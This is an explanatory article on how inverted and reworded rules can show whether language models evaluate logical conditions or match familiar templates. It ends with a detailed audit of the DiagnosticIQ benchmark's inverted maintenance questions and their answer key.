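# Do language models evaluate logical conditions or match familiar templates? Testing them with inverted and reworded rules

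## Two ways to answer a rule question correctly

A rule is a statement that an action or conclusion follows when stated conditions hold. People now ask language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) to apply rules such as those in tax codes, clinical guidelines and the alarm systems of large buildings. A model can reach the right answer by working out whether the conditions are true of the case, or by recognising a familiar kind of rule and giving the answer that usually goes with it. The difference matters when somebody edits the rule, because a model that relies on familiarity may keep giving the old answer.

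Suppose a technician gives a model the rule "If the fan is running and the temperature is above 80, inspect the valve," adds that the fan is running and the temperature is 85, and asks whether the rule calls for an inspection. *Evaluating* the rule means giving an answer that depends on whether its conditions are true in this case. Both are, so the answer is yes. *Template matching* means giving the answer that usually accompanies a rule that looks like this one, regardless of its actual conditions. Many passages in maintenance manuals mention a fan, a high temperature and a valve inspection together. A model that has learned this association can answer yes without comparing 85 with 80.

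Both routes lead to the correct answer, so even over a hundred questions of the same sort they would produce the same accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Jiang and Zhai (2026) argue in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a single accuracy figure on a fixed test mixes language understanding, memorisation, shortcuts and reasoning. The usual precaution, testing on questions kept out of the training data, does not help if those questions share the training data's regularities. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the pairs where it does follow, in both the training and test portions.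 A model can therefore get some answers right by treating "cat" as a sign that one sentence does not follow from the other.

### Two edits and what they predict

To tell the two strategies apart, we need questions on which they give different answers. An *inversion* is a small edit that changes the correct answer by reversing the logic of a rule or the truth of its conditions. For example, if "above" is replaced with "below" in the valve rule, the rule no longer calls for an inspection at 85 degrees, although it keeps nearly everything that made it look familiar. A *rewording* changes the wording, notation or logical form but leaves the correct answer the same, as in "Inspect the valve whenever the temperature exceeds 80 with the fan on."

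| Edit to the rule | Correct answer at 85 degrees, fan running | A model that evaluates | A model that matches templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion: "above 80" becomes "below 80" | Changes from yes to no | Changes its answer to no | Still answers yes |
| Rewording: "whenever the temperature exceeds 80 with the fan on" | Stays yes | Still answers yes | May lose the answer |

The "may" in the last cell matters because a model with a loose template (fan, heat and valve, in any order) will give the same answer to most rewordings without evaluating anything. A stable answer under rewording is therefore rather weak evidence of evaluation. Keeping the old answer after the rule is inverted is stronger evidence against evaluation, provided the question is about what this particular rule requires, since there might be some other good reason to inspect the valve.

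A program could get a perfect score on either test alone while ignoring the conditions. One that changes its answer whenever the text differs from the original would get every inversion right and every rewording wrong, and one that never changes its answer would do the opposite.

Real systems also trade one kind of error for the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defending image classifiers against changes that should not alter the label made them worse at detecting small changes that should. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 programming problems in two ways and gave them to language models. When they deleted more and more of a problem's text, the models still wrote programs that passed the original tests in 85% of cases. When they swapped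 a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs changed their behaviour. This was partly because the function had a descriptive name. Replacing it with a neutral placeholder cut the median share of programs that still solved the original problem from 46% to 34%.

That experiment is a looser version of the pair in the table. Deleting most of a problem's words is not a true rewording, because what remains may no longer determine an answer. Ismailov and Asanova also counted a program as having adapted if it failed the original tests, but a broken program fails them too, so the 54% is probably too high.

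Stability has a similar problem, since a model can be consistently wrong. Jiang and Zhai gave models ordering puzzles in two equivalent wordings ("Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy"), and GPT-5-mini got both versions wrong in 12.6% of pairs. A usable score must therefore require answers to be correct as well as matching.

### The logical vocabulary

A *condition* is one checkable part of a rule. The valve rule has two conditions, "the fan is running" (F) and "the temperature is above 80" (H). If V is "the valve needs inspecting", the rule is F ∧ H → V, where the arrow means "if … then".

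The symbol ∧ marks a *conjunction*, which joins conditions with "and" and is true only when all of them are true. A *disjunction*, F ∨ H, joins them with "or" and is true when one or both are true. *Negation*, ¬H, reverses the truth of a statement. Negating "above 80" gives "not above 80", which includes a temperature of exactly 80, while "below 80" does not. A test that uses a reading of 80 can therefore have the wrong answer key if the two phrases are used interchangeably.

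Four cases are enough to show how these operators change the rule:

| Case | F ∧ H | F ∨ H | F ∧ ¬H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan running, 85 degrees | true | true | false |
| Fan running, 75 degrees | false | true | true |
| Fan off, 85 degrees | false | true | false |
| Fan off, 75 degrees | false | false | false |

Changing "and" to "or" changes the answer in the two middle rows but not in the top row, where both conditions hold. So an edit to a rule's logic counts as an inversion only when the question describes a case where the old and new versions give different answers.

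Two statements have *logical equivalence* when they are true in exactly the same cases, so their columns in a table like this one are identical. The valve rule is equivalent to its *contrapositive*, ¬V → ¬(F ∧ H), which says that if the valve does not need inspecting, then it is not true that both the fan is running and the temperature is above 80. The second half is equivalent to ¬F ∨ ¬H, "the fan is off or the temperature is not above 80". Most readers need a moment to see that this is still the same rule. The rewording reverses the order of the parts, adds negations and turns an "and" into an "or", so it makes the rule look much less familiar than a synonym would.

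*Disjunctive normal form* is a standard way of writing conditions as a list of complete scenarios, with "and" inside each scenario and "or" between them. F ∧ H is already in this form, as a list with one entry. Suppose the rule also covers a pump, P: inspect the valve if the fan or the pump is running and the temperature is above 80. The conditions (F ∨ P) ∧ H expand to (F ∧ H) ∨ (P ∧ H), so either a running fan in the heat or a running pump in the heat is enough to trigger the rule. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses this expansion to turn engineers' maintenance rules into separate exam questions.

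### One model can do both

Evaluation and template matching are the ends of a range, and large models are unlikely to sit exactly at either end. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) treats a model's answers as a mixture of reasoning, memorisation and guessing, with a separate probability for each. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade exam questions by how much reasoning they need. The grades rose smoothly with a measurement taken inside two smaller models (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75), and programming tasks, which require both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle. Because the grades describe the questions, this result is only indirect evidence of the strategy a model uses on any one of them.

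More direct evidence comes from running both tests on the same material. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses school arithmetic problems that a model had already answered correctly without writing out any reasoning. One edit changed a single number so that the old answer became wrong, and the other paraphrased and reordered the text. On the English problems, a 32-billion-parameter model working without written reasoning gave the old answer to 32% of the problems with a changed number and the right answer to 81% of the paraphrased ones. With written reasoning, the figures were 20% and 99%.

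The paper concludes that the models partly memorise but largely recompute. The direction seems right, but the figures are rough. The models attempted each problem ten times, which gave an old answer more chances to appear in the number test and a right answer more chances to appear in the paraphrase test. About a tenth of the altered problems still had the same correct answer as the original, which inflates the apparent memorisation. Recomputation may be overstated too, because a model that abandons the old answer has not necessarily found the new one. The figures do rule out a single label for the whole model, because the same model gave the old answer to some problems and not to others, and the proportion changed when it could reason in writing.

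### Where the tests came from

Metamorphic testing, which software engineers used long before language models existed, checks a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. The tester needs to know how the outputs should relate, but not the correct output for any one input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language systems as CheckList, a method and software tool for building suites of behavioural tests. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline. Its directional tests make a change that should push the output a particular way. A commercial system for rating sentiment failed the invariance test on place names 20.8% of the time and a directional test that added insults 34.6% of the time. The directional test was more lenient than an inversion, because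 a system failed only if its rating became noticeably more positive, and one that ignored the insult would have passed.

Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in the same year, are closer to inversions. The people who built a dataset make small edits by hand to its test questions, usually changing the correct answer. For example, "Should uniforms be worn at school?" becomes "Should uniforms be banned at school?", so an argument against the original claim now supports the new one. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it answers every question in the set correctly. Across ten datasets, performance was up to 25% lower than on the original questions. Gardner and colleagues also noted that failing a test of this kind shows that a model has missed the distinction, but passing cannot confirm that it has grasped it, because nobody can write out all the nearby variants.

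*ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) applied the idea to logic, with both kinds of edit in one benchmark. Each item gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one example, Charlie is tall, and the rule says that Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so "Erin is kind" is true. Minimal logical edits add a condition or a negation. If the rule requires Charlie to be tall *and* round, the answer becomes unknown, but if it requires tall *or* round, the answer is still true. Logical paraphrases replace rules with equivalent ones, including contrapositives. The largest model that Sanyal and colleagues trained on similar problems, T5-11B, scored 0.94 (out of 1) on ordinary held-out questions, 0.83 on the paraphrases and 0.61 on the minimal edits. Three computer science graduate students scored 0.91 and 0.88 on a small sample of the two kinds of edit.

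A model that relies on familiar patterns would produce roughly these results, with fairly steady scores under rewording and poor scores when the logic changes. However, one of the benchmark's control experiments complicates this interpretation. Removing the "unknown" label from both training and testing raised the score of a smaller model, RoBERTa-Large, on the minimal edits from 0.47 to 0.83. Much of its difficulty was therefore in recognising that a conclusion no longer follows, which many inversions require. The tested models are also old. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) reports that GPT-4o gave fully valid proofs for 79.6% of a set of RobustLR problems when it reasoned step by step, and for 97.9% when a search algorithm organised the steps.

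Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?*, built a collection of everyday rules called ULogic. One rule is that a person who is allergic to a substance cannot eat food containing it. A model got credit only if it both affirmed the rule and rejected a flipped version with the opposite conclusion. This stricter scoring removes the advantage of a model that tends to say yes, which would otherwise score half marks on a balanced test. GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 models fell short of human annotators, most clearly on rules with several conditions. But the test did not supply the rules as premises to apply to a case, so the models had to know them already. A model could pass the allergy item by remembering that allergies go with not eating things, so the paired scoring guards against yes-saying more than against template matching.

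In *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) swapped the definitions of AND and OR in the prompt. Models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families applied the swapped definitions in fewer than 5% of cases. However, the worked examples in the same prompt still used the ordinary meanings, so a model that followed the examples was not simply ignoring the instructions. When the prompt included a demonstration of the swap, the rate for large models rose above 40%.

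Researchers still use this approach on newer systems. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) automatically edit logical operators while keeping the correct answer fixed. They find that models of every size and family they tried sometimes follow the change in structure but often lose track of its consequences.

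## Building an inversion with a certain correct answer

If the answer key for an inversion test is wrong, a model that evaluates the rule correctly will appear to be matching templates. Test designers can avoid this by writing the rule in logical form, changing one thing, computing the new answer with a program, and then checking that a careful reader of the English text would agree with it.

### From the rule to the answer key

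A one-line program can compute whether the valve rule, F ∧ H → V, requires an inspection in a given case. Rules with many clauses, priorities and exceptions need a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements. In *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) expressed legal and financial rules in Isabelle/HOL, proof-checking software, and used it to verify every answer.

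A solver will still compute the wrong answer if the translation into logic is wrong. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares different translations of the same legal provisions by finding cases where they give different answers. In one translation, a language model turned a procedural rule about the burden of proof into an extra condition, joined by "and", which made a legal definition too narrow. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that all the translations share, so the procedure still needs a human reader at the end.

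An edit can change a condition without changing the answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, edited the evidence in contract and eligibility cases while keeping the rule fixed. They deleted a piece of evidence or had GPT-5.4 reverse, replace, weaken or strengthen it. They then judged whether the condition it supported still held, and computed the decision from the conditions. Of the edits that changed a condition, 53% left the decision the same. Similarly, if the fan is off in the valve rule, lowering the temperature from 85 to 75 makes a second condition false, but the answer was already no.

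Three reviewers checked a random sample of 400 of these edited pairs. Before any corrections, the recorded state of the edited condition matched the reviewers' judgment in 90.75% of pairs, and the decision matched in 96.25%. The decisions matched more often because an error in one condition often doesn't change the outcome. A program had combined the conditions, so the errors came from judging what the edited English meant. The reviewers assumed the labels of the unedited cases were correct, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher.

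Deleting a fact requires a third possible answer, "cannot tell". When "and" joins the conditions, one false condition makes the answer no, even if others are unknown. If none are false but any are unknown, the answer is "cannot tell". So deleting the temperature changes the answer to "cannot tell" if the fan is running, but leaves it at no if the fan is off.

Models have difficulty judging which facts matter. Zhang and colleagues used their pairs to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether changing a given piece of evidence could alter the decision. It was correct in 68% of 207 test cases, compared with 60% for the same model without the training. Always answering "no" would have been correct in 59%.

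### Choosing what to change

Suppose the fan is running, the temperature is 85 and the valve is new. The original rule calls for an inspection, and any of five edits will change the answer:

| Edit | Example | New answer | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a fact across the threshold | The temperature is 75 | No inspection | Whether the answer depends on the temperature |
| Flip a comparison in the rule | "above 80" becomes "at most 80" | No inspection | Whether the model reads this rule's comparison |
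| Negate a condition | "the fan is running" becomes "the fan is not running" | No inspection | Whether the model handles a reversed condition |
| Add an exception | "… unless the valve is new" | No inspection | Whether a new clause can cancel a rule whose other conditions hold |
| Swap the conclusion | "inspect the valve" becomes "inspect the pump" | Inspect the pump | Whether the action comes from this rule |

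If a test changes a fact but not the rule, a model can pass by relying on a habit, such as recommending inspections when it is hot. Flipping the rule's comparison blocks this shortcut because the facts stay the same.

Negating a condition also blocks it, but this tests whether the model can handle the word "not" as well. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) includes questions with "neither … nor" answers, which were the hardest type for Llama-3.1-8B. For a question about where to buy a glass of wine, the right choice was "neither public park nor home kitchen", but the model chose "neither licensed restaurant nor home kitchen". A model that fails on a negated condition may therefore have trouble with negation in general.

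Swapping the conclusion is the weakest of the five edits when used alone, because a model can copy the word "pump" from the rule without checking the fan or the temperature. The test should therefore include cases where the rule does not apply.

Models can miss an exception that applies or invoke one that doesn't. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests exceptions to professional rules, the first error occurred in 3.5% of responses and the second in 1.3%. A test should therefore include both an old valve and a new one.

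The rule must also state its exception. In standard logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises (the statements a question supplies) still follows when more are added. *Belief Revision* (2024) starts with two premises that imply a student will study late in the library, then adds that she will do so if the library stays open. Many readers would now hesitate, because they take this to mean that she needs the library to be open, but a solver would still reach the same conclusion. Writing "unless the library is closed" into the rule, and stating whether it is closed, removes the ambiguity.

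Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, compared four kinds of small edits to the premises of existing logic problems: adding support for a conclusion, removing support, adding a fact that defeats the conclusion, and adding something irrelevant. Dhanda defines *inertia* as how often a model keeps an originally correct answer after an edit has made it wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% of the original problems correctly but only 47% of the edited ones, with an inertia of 60%. It got every problem right when the edit added support, and every problem wrong when the edit removed support or added a defeating fact. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to every edited problem, which happened to be correct whenever the edit removed support.

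Each test covered only 20 or 30 problems, on small models that could not reason in writing. The original and edited questions also came in the same conversation, so some of the inertia may come from repeating an earlier answer. Asking each version in a separate conversation is safer.

An inversion also needs a control edit of similar size that doesn't change the correct answer. Wu and colleagues changed one fact in each of 250 cases, once to change the correct answer and once to keep it the same. After answering the original correctly, the three model configurations they tested failed to give the new answer in 13% to 24% of cases. But the control edits also led to a changed or missing answer in 23% to 34% of cases, so some of the failures to update may come from general instability rather than a tendency to repeat the old answer. The models got all three versions right in only 38% to 48%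 of cases.

Some rules are too vague for a program to apply. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, replaced strict safety policies with lenient ones, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as expected. This shows that the models responded to the policy, but without a computed answer for each case, we can't tell whether the right verdicts changed.

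### Negation and boundary errors

A tester who wants to reverse all the conditions of the valve rule might write "If the fan is off and the temperature is not above 80, inspect the valve." This negates each condition separately, which is not the same as negating the two together:

| Case | F ∧ H | Correct negation: ¬F ∨ ¬H | Common mistake: ¬F ∧ ¬H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan running, 85 degrees | true | false | false |
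| Fan running, 75 degrees | false | true | false |
| Fan off, 85 degrees | false | true | false |
| Fan off, 75 degrees | false | true | true |

The two versions differ in the middle rows. The correct version, which also appeared in the contrapositive, follows the De Morgan law that the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B". The other De Morgan law is that the negation of "A or B" is "not A and not B".

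Human checkers can make the same mistake. Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions*, found that people understand "and" statements more easily than "or" statements, but find denied "and" statements harder than denied "or" statements, as López-Astorga (2016) reports in *Mental Logic and the Denials of Conjunctions and Disjunctions*. A denied "and" leaves three possible cases to consider, as the table shows, while a denied "or" leaves only one. It therefore helps to give reviewers the table along with the sentence.

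The correct negation of "above 80" is "at most 80", not "below 80":

| Temperature | Above 80 | Below 80 | At most 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | true | false | false |
| 80 | false | false | true |
| 75 | false | true | true |

At 80 degrees, neither the "above" rule nor the "below" rule requires an inspection, so the answer stays "no" when one rule is swapped for the other.

Some technical fields also give comparison signs a special meaning. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell which versions of a software package satisfy a rule. In Cargo, the package manager for the Rust programming language, ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later. Models often took it to mean anything after 1.0.0 and so accepted version 1.0.5. Putting the convention in the prompt corrected the error, so a test of rule evaluation should state any such convention.

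Another common error is to treat a rule that does not apply as a reason against its action. The truth table for the whole rule shows why this is wrong:

| Conditions hold (F ∧ H) | Valve needs inspecting (V) | F ∧ H → V |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

When the conditions are false, the rule doesn't determine the answer to "Should the technician inspect the valve?", but "Does this rule call for an inspection?" still has a certain answer.

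The same table shows why a tester should not invert a rule by putting "It is false that" in front of it. The conditional is false only in the second row, so denying it means that the conditions hold and the valve does not need inspecting. The result describes a case and is no longer an instruction. People also often misread such denials. *Inferences from the negation of counterfactual and semifactual conditionals* reports that, in experiments with conditionals about imagined situations, people given a denial of "if A, then B" inferred "not A and not B" more often than the correct "A and not B".

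### Changing only the rule

The strongest design holds the facts and the answer options fixed and changes only the stated rule. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) explain why this design is needed in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* Their model, Certo, is a version of Qwen3-4B that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. In its most accurate form, it reads the case, the rule and one action together. A faster form processes the actions separately so it can store and reuse the results. When choosing the action a rule requires from 17 options, the most accurate form was right 100% of the time and the faster form 24%.

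To recover the loss, the researchers trained the faster form on pairs of situations that differ in one condition. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past its deadline, in which case the correct action is "deny_out_of_window". One request is within the deadline and the other is past it. A program computed the correct actions, and the options always included the tempting wrong one. The trained model answered both situations correctly in 98.7% of 150 new pairs, compared with 30% before this training and 29% for a copy trained for the same number of extra steps on unrelated data. A second training run reached 100%.

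Rajput and colleagues still decline to call this rule-following, because the facts changed within each pair and the rule did not. Without the payment policy, the situation would still include a request past the deadline, and one option would still have "deny" and "out of window" in its name, so a model could match the two. The test used new wordings and new combinations of rules, so the model had not simply memorised the training examples, but it may have learned a general habit of matching situations to option names. On 36 short questions with real rules written by people, the faster form scored 50% both before and after the training.

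In the rule-only version, the requests in both prompts are past the deadline. The exception covers requests "past the deadline" in one prompt and "within the deadline" in the other, so the correct action changes from denying the payment to releasing it. Rajput and colleagues propose this test, with two baselines, as future work.

The *deleted-rule baseline* removes the rule from both prompts. The prompts are then identical, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt cannot get both right. Its answer shows which action it favours on the facts and options alone. If the model's errors with the rule present mostly consist of choosing that action, it is probably falling back on a default. For pairs in which a fact changes, the baseline shows how many a model can solve without the rule.

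The *shuffled-rule baseline* gives each case a rule from a different item. The prompt looks much the same, but its rule no longer decides the case. A model that still agrees with the original answers is not relying on the rule. "Shuffled" can also mean reordering a list of rules, which should not change the answer.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran parts of this design in *Verdict Without the Rule*. They gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Deleting the rule changed the verdict in 5% of cases, replacing it with a rule from another area changed it in 8%, and changing "must" to "must not" changed it in 7%. The four general-purpose models were right at least 90% of the time with the rule and almost as often without it, so they didn't need the rule to decide most cases.

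However, this study did not compute the correct verdict under each edited rule, so an unchanged verdict may have been right. The prompt also cut every rule off at 300 characters, which may have removed the decisive clause in some cases. In the cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, replacing the rule changed the verdict at least 73% of the time. This suggests the models do use the rule in some cases, although the result is partly expected, since replacing a rule also removes the original.

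Deleting a rule creates a test with a definite correct answer if the remaining rules are meant to be complete. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took messages that violated a safety policy and removed only the violated rules, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply supplied policies, switched in only 36%.

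*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the full design, using images. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a program applied the policy to the facts that most of them agreed on. Nearly every image appeared both with policies that allow it and with policies that block it. GPT-5.4 answered 68% of individual questions correctly but scored only 45.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit only for correctly handling the change of policy. People who answered the questions without seeing the key scored only about 89%, so the computed answers are still open to dispute.

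A pair that differs only in the rule still leaves one shortcut, because a model could learn to answer yes to rules containing "above" and no to rules containing "at most". In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) remove this shortcut by combining each of two rules with each of two situations, so that neither the rule nor the situation alone predicts the answer. The fast detectors they tested failed, while step-by-step reasoning succeeded.

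### Four matched items from one rule

The valve rule can provide such a set. Its two versions are "If the fan is running and the temperature is above 80, inspect the valve" and "If the fan is running and the temperature is at most 80, inspect the valve." In every item the fan is running, and the question is "Does this rule call for an inspection of the valve?" The last three columns give the answers of models that take shortcuts.

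| Item | Rule | Temperature | Correct answer | Always says yes | Uses only the temperature | Uses only the rule's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 80 | 85 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | above 80 | 75 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | at most 80 | 85 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | at most 80 | 75 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Items 1 and 3 differ only in the rule, as do items 2 and 4. Each shortcut gets exactly two of the four items right, while a model that evaluates the rule gets all four. Random guessing would also get all four right in one set out of 16, so a test needs many such sets. Adding a temperature of exactly 80 would also test the boundary, since the answer is no under the "above" rule and yes under the "at most" rule.

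## Auditing an inversion test: the maintenance rules of DiagnosticIQ

In May 2026 De Silva and colleagues, mostly at IBM, released DiagnosticIQ, a benchmark about maintaining building equipment. One version flips the comparisons in the questions, so that "above" becomes "below". The model that scored best on the unflipped questions still gave the original answer to 63% of the flipped ones. The researchers concluded that language models recognise maintenance rules as familiar templates and do not evaluate their conditions.

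They may be right, but the test differs from the designs in the previous section in ways that cast doubt on its answer key. Even a model that reasoned well might have kept many of its original answers.

### How a rule becomes a question

The DiagnosticIQ benchmark is built from 118 rules that engineers wrote for systems that monitor large buildings. The rule set began in 2011 with 18 rules for three kinds of equipment and now covers 16 kinds, including air handlers, chillers, boilers and pumps. Each rule lists conditions on sensor readings that must all hold for a set time, followed by the faults or repairs a technician should consider. One rule for a computer-room air conditioner applies when the unit is running but the air returning to it is no more than 3°F warmer than the air it sends out. A unit that removes so little heat is probably not cooling properly.

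A program expands each rule's conditions into disjunctive normal form, the list of complete scenarios described earlier, and builds separate multiple-choice questions on each scenario. In *selection* questions, which make up 77.4% of the benchmark, the right option is an action from the rule, and the wrong options come from the 25 rules whose conditions are least similar to that rule's. In *elimination* questions, the other 22.6%, the model has to find the option that does not belong to the rule. The procedure yields 6,690 questions, with dozens per rule, so questions from the same rule are far from independent.

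The prompt contains a short description of the equipment, a list of readings and how long they have lasted, followed by a question such as "what is the MOST likely cause among the options?" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.8% of these ordinary questions correctly, the highest score among the 29 models on the leaderboard. Nine practising engineers averaged 45.0% on a sample of 40.

### What happened when the comparisons flipped

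To build the inversion variant, De Silva and colleagues replaced every "<" with ">" and every "≤" with "≥", and vice versa. They also added the option "None of the above" and scored it as the only correct answer. They reasoned that the rule no longer applies to the flipped readings, so nothing supports the original action. A model that evaluates conditions should choose the new option, while one that matches templates should keep giving the original answer. A model's *persistence rate* is the share of inverted questions on which it still gives the original answer.

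| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Kept the old answer | Chose "None of the above" | Chose another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 61.4% | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Small | 60.2% | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

De Silva and colleagues compare these figures with a more favourable result. Five maintenance experts rated 27 explanations that another model, Mistral Large, wrote for ordinary questions, and most of the ratings were good. They take this to mean that models reason acceptably when a rule takes its usual form but fail to notice when it has been reversed, and conclude that current models treat industrial rules "more as templates to recognize than as conditions to evaluate". As further support, they cite a loss of accuracy when they rewrote the conditions in prose, and very uneven accuracy from one rule to the next. They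 also suggest that more capable models may be more confidently wrong, because Opus had both the best ordinary score and the highest persistence rate.

### The prompt does not state the rule

The strongest design in the previous section holds the facts fixed and changes a rule stated in the prompt, but the printed DiagnosticIQ prompt contains no rule. Its "conditions" are readings from one machine, and the flip changes those readings. The rule that links them to a repair is only in the engineers' documents, so the model has to rely on what it already knows about which faults produce which readings. Removing the one-line description of the equipment lowered three models' accuracy by 8.6 to 10.2 percentage points, which shows that background knowledge matters here.

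The variant is therefore a useful test of whether a model's diagnosis changes when the readings change, but it does not test whether the model applies a rule it has been given.

The answer key, however, depends on the unstated rule. It marks the original action wrong because the flipped readings no longer satisfy the rule's conditions. But as the truth table in the previous section showed, when a rule's conditions are false, its conclusion can still be true or false. A technician uses an alarm rule to decide when to suspect a fault, and the fault can be present even when the alarm is silent. The question in the prompt is also about the most likely cause, which is an engineering matter, rather than about whether the rule calls for the repair.

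One of the published examples concerns a chiller, a machine that cools water for air conditioning. The chiller is not running ("Run Status = 0"), but it has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours. The possible explanations offered are excessive cooling, an oil heater, clogged filters and excess equipment left on. The answer marked correct is the oil heater, which keeps the lubricant warm while the machine is idle.

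Flipping the comparison gives a stopped chiller that has drawn *less* than 5 kW for three hours. (The other reading uses an equals sign, so it doesn't change.) The oil heater is still a possible explanation, since a heater drawing 3 kW would fit the new reading. But a chiller drawing no power would fit it too, and then there would be nothing to explain and "None of the above" would be a good answer. The flipped question therefore has no certain answer. Since the question asks only what *could* explain the readings, and the other three options are no more plausible than before, a competent engineer might well stay with the oil heater.

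Even the original version of this question is somewhat debatable. The expert who reviewed a model's explanation gave it 10 out of 10, and added that it hinted at a case for "excess equipment is on", because an auxiliary component was running.

Other rules invert much more cleanly. In the computer-room example, the inverted condition describes a unit whose returning air is *at least* 3°F warmer than the air it sends out, which is how a working air conditioner behaves. The condition no longer gives a reason to suspect a fault, so "None of the above" is a sensible answer key.

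Some flips produce readings that make no sense. The sample prompt in the paper describes an air handler on a day when the outside temperature is below the setpoint (the target temperature) and above 37°F. Flipping both comparisons puts the outside temperature above the setpoint and below 37°F, which is possible only if the setpoint is below 37°F. Flipping either comparison alone would have stopped the rule from applying. Given such readings, a model may reasonably pick the option that best fits the parts that still make sense.

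The flip would also leave unchanged any scenario that consisted only of states such as "running" or "not reporting", because there would be no comparison to reverse. The old answer would still be right.

### Elimination questions in the inverted set

Elimination questions raise a more definite problem. Suppose a question lists four faults, three of which could explain the readings, and asks for the one that could not. After the flip, that fault still does not explain the readings, so the old answer is still right and "None of the above" is wrong, though the other three faults may now be right answers too.

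De Silva and colleagues do not say whether the inverted set includes these questions, but their percentages suggest that it does. The three shares for Opus correspond to 4,244, 1,387 and 1,059 answers, which add up to 6,690, the size of the whole benchmark. The shares for the two Mistral models also match whole numbers of answers out of 6,690. Whole numbers of answers out of the 5,180 selection questions cannot produce all nine percentages.

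If that inference is correct, the key marks the right answer as wrong on about 1,510 questions. The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the effect on persistence rates. Opus answers 78.9% of ordinary elimination questions correctly. If it gave the same answers after the flip, about 1,190 of its 4,244 persistent answers came from elimination questions, and its persistence rate on the selection questions alone was about 59%. The same calculation gives about 45% for Mistral Medium and 44% for Mistral Small. So including the elimination questions probably raised the persistence rates by around five points, far too little to explain the overall result.

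Doubtful answer keys like the chiller one could matter more, because nobody knows how common they are. If the old answer were still right in a third of the inverted questions, and Opus kept it in all of those, it would still have kept a wrong answer on about 45% of the rest. Doubtful keys could explain its whole persistence rate only if the old answer were still right in nearly two-thirds of the inverted questions. That seems high, though not impossible when the competing options come from the least similar rules in the collection.

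### Is the strongest model the most inert?

After the flip, Opus gave the answer in the original key 13 points more often than Mistral Medium. This measure counts those answers whether or not the model had chosen them before the flip. A model that gets 60% of the ordinary questions right has fewer correct answers to keep than one that gets 78% right. Dhanda's measure of inertia, described in the previous section, avoids this problem by counting only the questions that a model originally answered correctly.

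The published tables do not allow the same calculation, because they give totals and not the answers to individual questions. Dividing each model's persistence rate by its ordinary accuracy gives an approximation:

| Model | Persistence rate | Ordinary accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.43% | 77.76% | 0.82 |
| Mistral Medium | 50.19% | 61.43% | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small | 48.75% | 60.15% | 0.81 |

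The ratios are almost identical, so relative to its initial accuracy, Opus was no more likely than the other two models to choose the old answers. It also scored highest on the inverted questions by the benchmark's own answer key.

This calculation uses *micro* accuracy, which weights every question equally, because the persistence rates do the same. The leaderboard ranks models by *macro* accuracy, which averages over the kinds of equipment, and Opus scores 73.6% on that measure. The ratio is still only a rough guide, and it would be misleading if the ordinary and inverted sets contained different questions, or if many models answered wrongly before the flip and then chose the originally correct answer after it. Anyone with the models' answers to individual questions could settle this in a few minutes by counting, for each model, only the questions it had answered correctly before the flip.

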